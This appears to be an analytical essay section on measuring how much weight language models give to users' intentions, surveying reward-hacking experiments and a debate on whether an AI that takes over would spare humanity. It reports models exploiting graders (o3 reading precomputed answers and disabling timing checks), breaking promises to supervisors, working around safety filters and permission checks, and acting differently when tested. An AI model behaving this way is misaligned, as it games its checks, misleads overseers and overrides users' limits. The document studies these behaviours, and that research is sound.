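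Researchers can also look for indifference by repeating the same choices. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, showed 308 people the same 15 sets of money lotteries five times, without feedback. The researchers counted a person's switching between two lotteries as indifference only if all of that person's choices fitted one ranking that allowed ties. About a quarter of people met that standard in all 75 choices, and around half of those had at least one tie. But the share who chose as if they had strict preferences nearly doubled between the first round and the last, to 57.5%. Some of the early switching therefore came from inexperience, and an observer could have mistaken it for indifference.

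None of these three experiments involved a stranger's payoff. An experimenter could combine the methods by giving people Charness and Rabin's free choice and paying them a cent if they tick both outcomes. People who took the cent would have a weight close to zero, and the choices of those who refused it would show whether their weight was positive or negative.

### Using the designs on artificial agents

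These percentages are a poor guide to how likely a robot is to give vases zero weight. They describe people, mostly students, who reacted to falling behind and to being treated badly. An artificial agent may have neither reaction, or may have others that no human experiment would reveal. Even among people, the share classed as selfish ranged from 16% to 47% in experiments with nearly the same design.

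The experimental designs transfer more easily to artificial agents. If the delivery robot breaks a vase when the side door is just as good, an experimenter can add a small bonus for using the side door. A robot that puts zero weight on the vase will switch, but one that puts a negative weight on it will keep breaking the vase until the bonus is large enough. Without this test, an observer who assumed that weights cannot be negative would report zero for both robots.

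The robot could also submit a list of acceptable routes. It would get a small bonus for each route on the list, and a random draw would decide which one it takes. This requires an agent that can give a list and that takes the draw into account when choosing what to include. A network that outputs only its next move cannot give a list.

Any such bonus must also be something the agent wants. Economists can safely assume that students prefer more money to less, but a program may be indifferent to a payment that exists only in the description of a game. The experimenter should first offer two options that differ only in the size of the bonus. If the agent doesn't reliably choose the larger bonus, its responses to the bonus in other choices can't be used to measure how much weight it gives any goal.

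## Language models that know what was intended and do otherwise

An observer can ask a language model what it thinks the user wanted, which nobody could ask the network that ran past the coin in CoinRun. A correct answer rules out misunderstanding, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gives to what the user wanted.

### Cheating that the model recognizes

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases from the organization's tests of AI models. In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it. The program also disabled the step that the scorer needed to measure its true running time.

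After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user intended, so those cases may be misunderstandings.

Several other groups have measured how often models do this. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on building programs that predict a number or a category from a table of data. Each table contained an optional shortcut, such as rows in the training data that nearly duplicated rows in the test data. The shortcut raised the score the agent could see but did not work on a hidden test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects results from many developers and testers. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for coding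 problems that no honest program can solve.

| Model | Setting | Runs with reward hacking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | HCAST, a set of software tasks | 0.7% | METR |
| o3 | One AI research task | 100% | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks | About 80%, including failed attempts | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding problems | 45% | *Reward Hacking* |
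| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Seven agents | Prediction tasks with a shortcut | 57.1% | Prasad and colleagues |

Rates in ordinary use can be far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that when staff used the model, it sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish the user's task, and sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. Such cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored.

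Agents show awareness of shortcuts more often than they question them. Prasad and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of hacked runs. For six of the seven agents, at least 88% of these runs showed some awareness of the shortcut. But DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 78% of its hacked runs and explicitly questioned whether it was valid in 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 35%. Only the runs where an agent questioned the shortcut and used it anyway clearly resemble o3's ten answers of "no".

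### Why these cases fit two hypotheses

Suppose a model maximizes its score plus w times a secondary objective, which is 1 if the model does what the user intended and 0 otherwise. If honest work scores 0.6 on average and cheating scores 1, then honest work is worth 0.6 + w and cheating is worth 1. An optimal model therefore cheats at every weight below 0.4, including zero.

Real models cheat in some runs and not in others, so a Boltzmann-rational agent is a better comparison. Its log-odds of cheating are β(g − w), where g is the gain in score from cheating, including the value of any effort saved. The table uses β = 2.

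| Gain from cheating | Cheats at zero weight | Cheats at a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 27% |

Both models cheat less when cheating gains them less, so an experiment that shows only this decline doesn't show that the model gives the user's intention any weight. To separate the hypotheses, the experimenter must either know the gain in the units of the model's objective or include a case where cheating gains the model nothing.

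### Changing the gain from cheating

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, changed the gain from hacking by making the puzzles harder to solve honestly. Five models played on a simulated computer where one file contained the solution and the game's code contained an exploitable bug. The researchers cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and raised the number of disks in Tower of Hanoi from three to seven. For most models and games, hacking became more common as the puzzles got harder, as the table above predicts for both weights.

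On the easiest puzzles, cheating and solving honestly are close to a tie. A capable model can solve a three-disk tower in seven moves, so cheating saves it only a little effort. If such a model still cheated about half the time, that would suggest it gives a weight near zero to doing what was intended. But the basic instructions did not forbid reading other files, so a model might open the solution without thinking that anyone would mind.

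Roth and colleagues also varied the effort of cheating across six levels. At the lowest, the instructions told the model where the solution file was, and at the highest, the file was encrypted and buried among decoys. Cheating became rarer as it took more effort. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, always read the file when the instructions gave its location and never otherwise, even when a single command would have revealed it. The effort of one command is a poor explanation for such a large change. The two models may have taken the mention of the file as permission, in which case reading it would not have conflicted with the secondary objective.

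Prasad and colleagues made honest work easier by providing more data. The share of hacked runs fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000. It didn't fall in one of their three tasks, perhaps because the shortcut was still the easiest way to get a high score. In another task, the categories were random, so no honest program could do better than chance. Cheating could raise the score a lot there, yet only 16% of runs counted as hacked. However, the instructions for all tasks forbade using the test answers, which was the main way to cheat on that task. Copying from near-duplicates, by contrast, broke no explicit rule in half of the runs. The judges also didn't count runs in which the agent looked at the answers but didn't use them in its final program.

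Cheating made the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counts as success. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several long tasks. Honest work is probably most likely to fail on such tasks, so even a model that gives the user's intention a fairly large weight might cheat on them.

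*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports an experiment in which single agents work on 20 programming problems, each in three versions. With the original tests, an honest program can earn full marks, so cheating saves only effort, which is close to a tie. In the other two versions, one test is faulty or contradicts another, so an honest program may be unable to pass. Some agents also see a working cheat, either as plain code, as a teammate's accepted submission, or as an accepted submission with a higher score. The last two conditions differ only in the reward for the cheat, so comparing them resembles a bonus test. But an agent that sees an accepted cheat with a high score may also conclude that cheating is allowed.

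### Changing the instructions

An experimenter can leave the scoring alone and state the user's intention more clearly. METR added a sentence or two to one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
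| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. Either o3 gave them no weight, or the score outweighed them. METR notes that the Alzheimer's story was somewhat contrived and that o3 may not have believed it.

Other models did respond. In half of their runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against shortcuts that would not work on new data. The average rate of hacking fell by only 6 percentage points, but GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, a shift of about 1 in the log-odds. The rule would not have changed the behavior of a model whose only goal was the visible score. DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked 8 percentage points more often with the rule.

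The same model can also respond differently to an instruction in different tasks. According to the summary of Anthropic's report, an instruction not to hack reduced Claude Opus 4.6's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 45% to 37.5%, but its rate rose from 24% to 31.6% on impossible tasks that involved using a computer through its screen. For Claude Mythos Preview, the instruction reduced the rate from 37.5% to 20% on the coding problems and from 13.3% to 3.8% on the screen tasks.

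Roth and colleagues also raised the stakes. Some instructions promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and others told the model that another model would replace it if it lost. This made little difference, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less when the stakes were higher. These models therefore probably placed little value on the stated rewards, so researchers can't use those rewards as a bonus to measure a goal's weight.

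GPT-5.4 may have followed the rule because it gives some weight to the user's wishes, or because it took the rule as a sign that someone would check for shortcuts and mark them down. In the second case, the model could still care only about its score.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents described an automated grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. One pair of styles was single and double quotation marks, which are tied as far as the task is concerned because the choice doesn't affect whether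 a program works.

Suppose the model's habits add b to the log-odds of using single quotation marks, the grader's preference adds or subtracts G, and the users' preference adds or subtracts U. If the grader prefers single marks and the users prefer double marks in the first copy's documents, and these preferences are swapped for the other copy, the log-odds are b + G − U for the first and b − G + U for the second. The difference is 2(G − U), which removes the effect of habits but shows only whether the grader or the users have more influence. A model with G = 1 and U = 0 gives the same result as one with G = 2 and U = 1, so the method can't show whether the users' wishes have a small weight or none.

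Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. How the models weighed those three against each other changed much less. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that led it to hack its tests increased the grader's influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points.

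They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | 24% | 9% |

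The difference in log-odds grew from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. But the grader's preference may have outweighed leadership's wish for honesty, so the 87% doesn't show that this wish had no weight.

A more direct test would give only one party a preference. Højmark and colleagues tried this in early experiments with models they had trained to please a particular authority, but the test failed because the models guessed the missing preferences. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. Researchers could instead tell the model explicitly that the grader scores both styles equally while users prefer one. If the model believed this, any positive weight on users' wishes would favor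 the users' style. Repeating the test with the users' preference reversed would cancel out any habit of using one style.

The method also assumes that training on the documents changes only the intended beliefs. Both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version of o3, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a result of zero for a new model could mean the documents had failed.

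### Does one stable reward describe a language model?

All these inferences assume that the model's objectives stay the same from one test to the next. As earlier sections described, small changes in wording and option order can change a model's choices, and models may behave differently when they think they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues found that when GPT-5.5's instructions described a conflict between the grader and users, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. An observer could wrongly conclude that the model gives weight to users' wishes. Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training partly to avoid this problem.

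A model's comments about being tested don't reliably show whether it has noticed the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without saying so. METR found substantial reasoning about the test environment when it tested Sol.

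How often a model cheats also depends on the kind of cheating available. In the experiments by Roth and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast used hidden solutions in 56% of its runs but never tampered with an opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 used hidden solutions in 10% of its runs but read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. A single weight could still fit these results, because the kinds of cheating differ in how much they gain, how much effort they take and how much they harm the secondary objective.

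In a series of ten Wordle games, models that had cheated once almost always did so again. The first offense may have lowered the weight they gave to doing what was intended, but they had also learned where the solution was, which made cheating easier. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling every model where the solution is before the first game.

There is also evidence that models have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* tested whether a single utility function could account for models' choices between pairs of outcomes across many scenarios, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences. Højmark and colleagues found that their results for three unrelated coding styles were closely correlated, which they would not expect if each result reflected a quirk of one style. In most of their tests, their method also identified the authority they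 had trained a model to please, though it often failed for a model trained to please users.

Consistent answers about hypothetical outcomes may not predict what a model does during a task. METR points out that models say they would never cheat and then cheat. A utility function estimated from a model's answers could therefore give the user's intention a large weight, while one estimated from its work would give it little or none. Forced choices do make it easy for an experimenter to create ties, by offering two outcomes that differ only in whether the user's intention is met. A model that picks the outcome that meets it, regardless of which is presented first, appears to give the intention a positive weight, at least when answering questions.

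### Would a tiny weight on human welfare matter?

For most practical purposes, a model that gives people's wishes a weight of one billionth is no better than a model that ignores them. For an AI powerful enough to take control of the world, that difference could decide whether humanity survives. Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, debated this under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*

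Soares asks why an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it. Human bodies and the human habitat contain energy and materials that the AI could use for its own goals. If the AI gives humanity a weight of zero, any gain from taking them, however small, is enough reason to do so.

Christiano replies with an estimate that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a trillion to one part in a billion. Let the primary return be the share of all available resources that the AI can use, and the secondary return be 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it doesn't. The threshold weight is then between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹, and an AI with a higher weight would spare humanity. Christiano therefore thinks the debate should be about whether an AI would care even a tiny amount about humans.

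Sparing humanity might require the AI to give up other things too, which would raise the threshold. Killing most people might be the easiest way for an AI to win a conflict. Christiano finds this especially plausible for a weak AI. He argues in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that an advanced civilization could make the risk of serious human interference negligible using less than a trillionth of its resources. Rapid industrial growth might also wreck the human habitat, and he finds it harder to estimate how much the AI would give up by avoiding that. If it gave up 1% of its primary return, the threshold would be 0.01, and a weight of one billionth would make no difference. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

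He expects AIs to have some concern for humans, partly because people show some concern for weaker creatures. He believes humanity would devote much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting the preferences of any weak agents that exist. If an AI had even a thousandth of that concern, the weight it gave humans would be about at the top of his range of thresholds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, has argued that such an AI would not leave even a little sunlight for Earth. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose very little by sparing that light. But a small loss is a reason to spare Earth only if the AI gives human welfare some positive weight, and Yudkowsky thinks it would most likely give it none. Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about the AI's probable goals, and much less about how much it would lose.

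A positive weight on something related to humans might not be enough. Christiano points out that at such low thresholds, a tiny wish to harm people would also be decisive. The AI might also value humans in a way that conflicts with what they want. If it cared only that some humans exist, it could keep a few of them and use the rest of the planet for something else.

Other minor goals could compete for the same resources. Suppose using the Earth would add 10⁻⁹ to the AI's primary return and 10⁻⁸ to its return from an unrelated hobby. The weight on human survival would then have to exceed 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ for the AI to spare the Earth. A critic of Christiano makes a related point about human kindness, asking how many of a person's children would have to face starvation before that person would kill a dog for meat. People who care about dogs may still kill one if sparing it requires a large enough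 sacrifice. An AI's concern for humans could likewise be too weak to protect them early in its rise to power, when sparing them would mean giving up a lot, even if it would have been enough later.

Current experiments can't measure weights this small. If the model's log-odds shifted by 10⁻⁹ at an exact tie, an observer would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ choices to detect the shift by the standard used earlier. Tests of reward hacking involve much larger gains from cheating. When METR told o3 that the work would help Alzheimer's research, o3 still cheated. This doesn't show whether o3 gave the patients a weight of one billionth or none.
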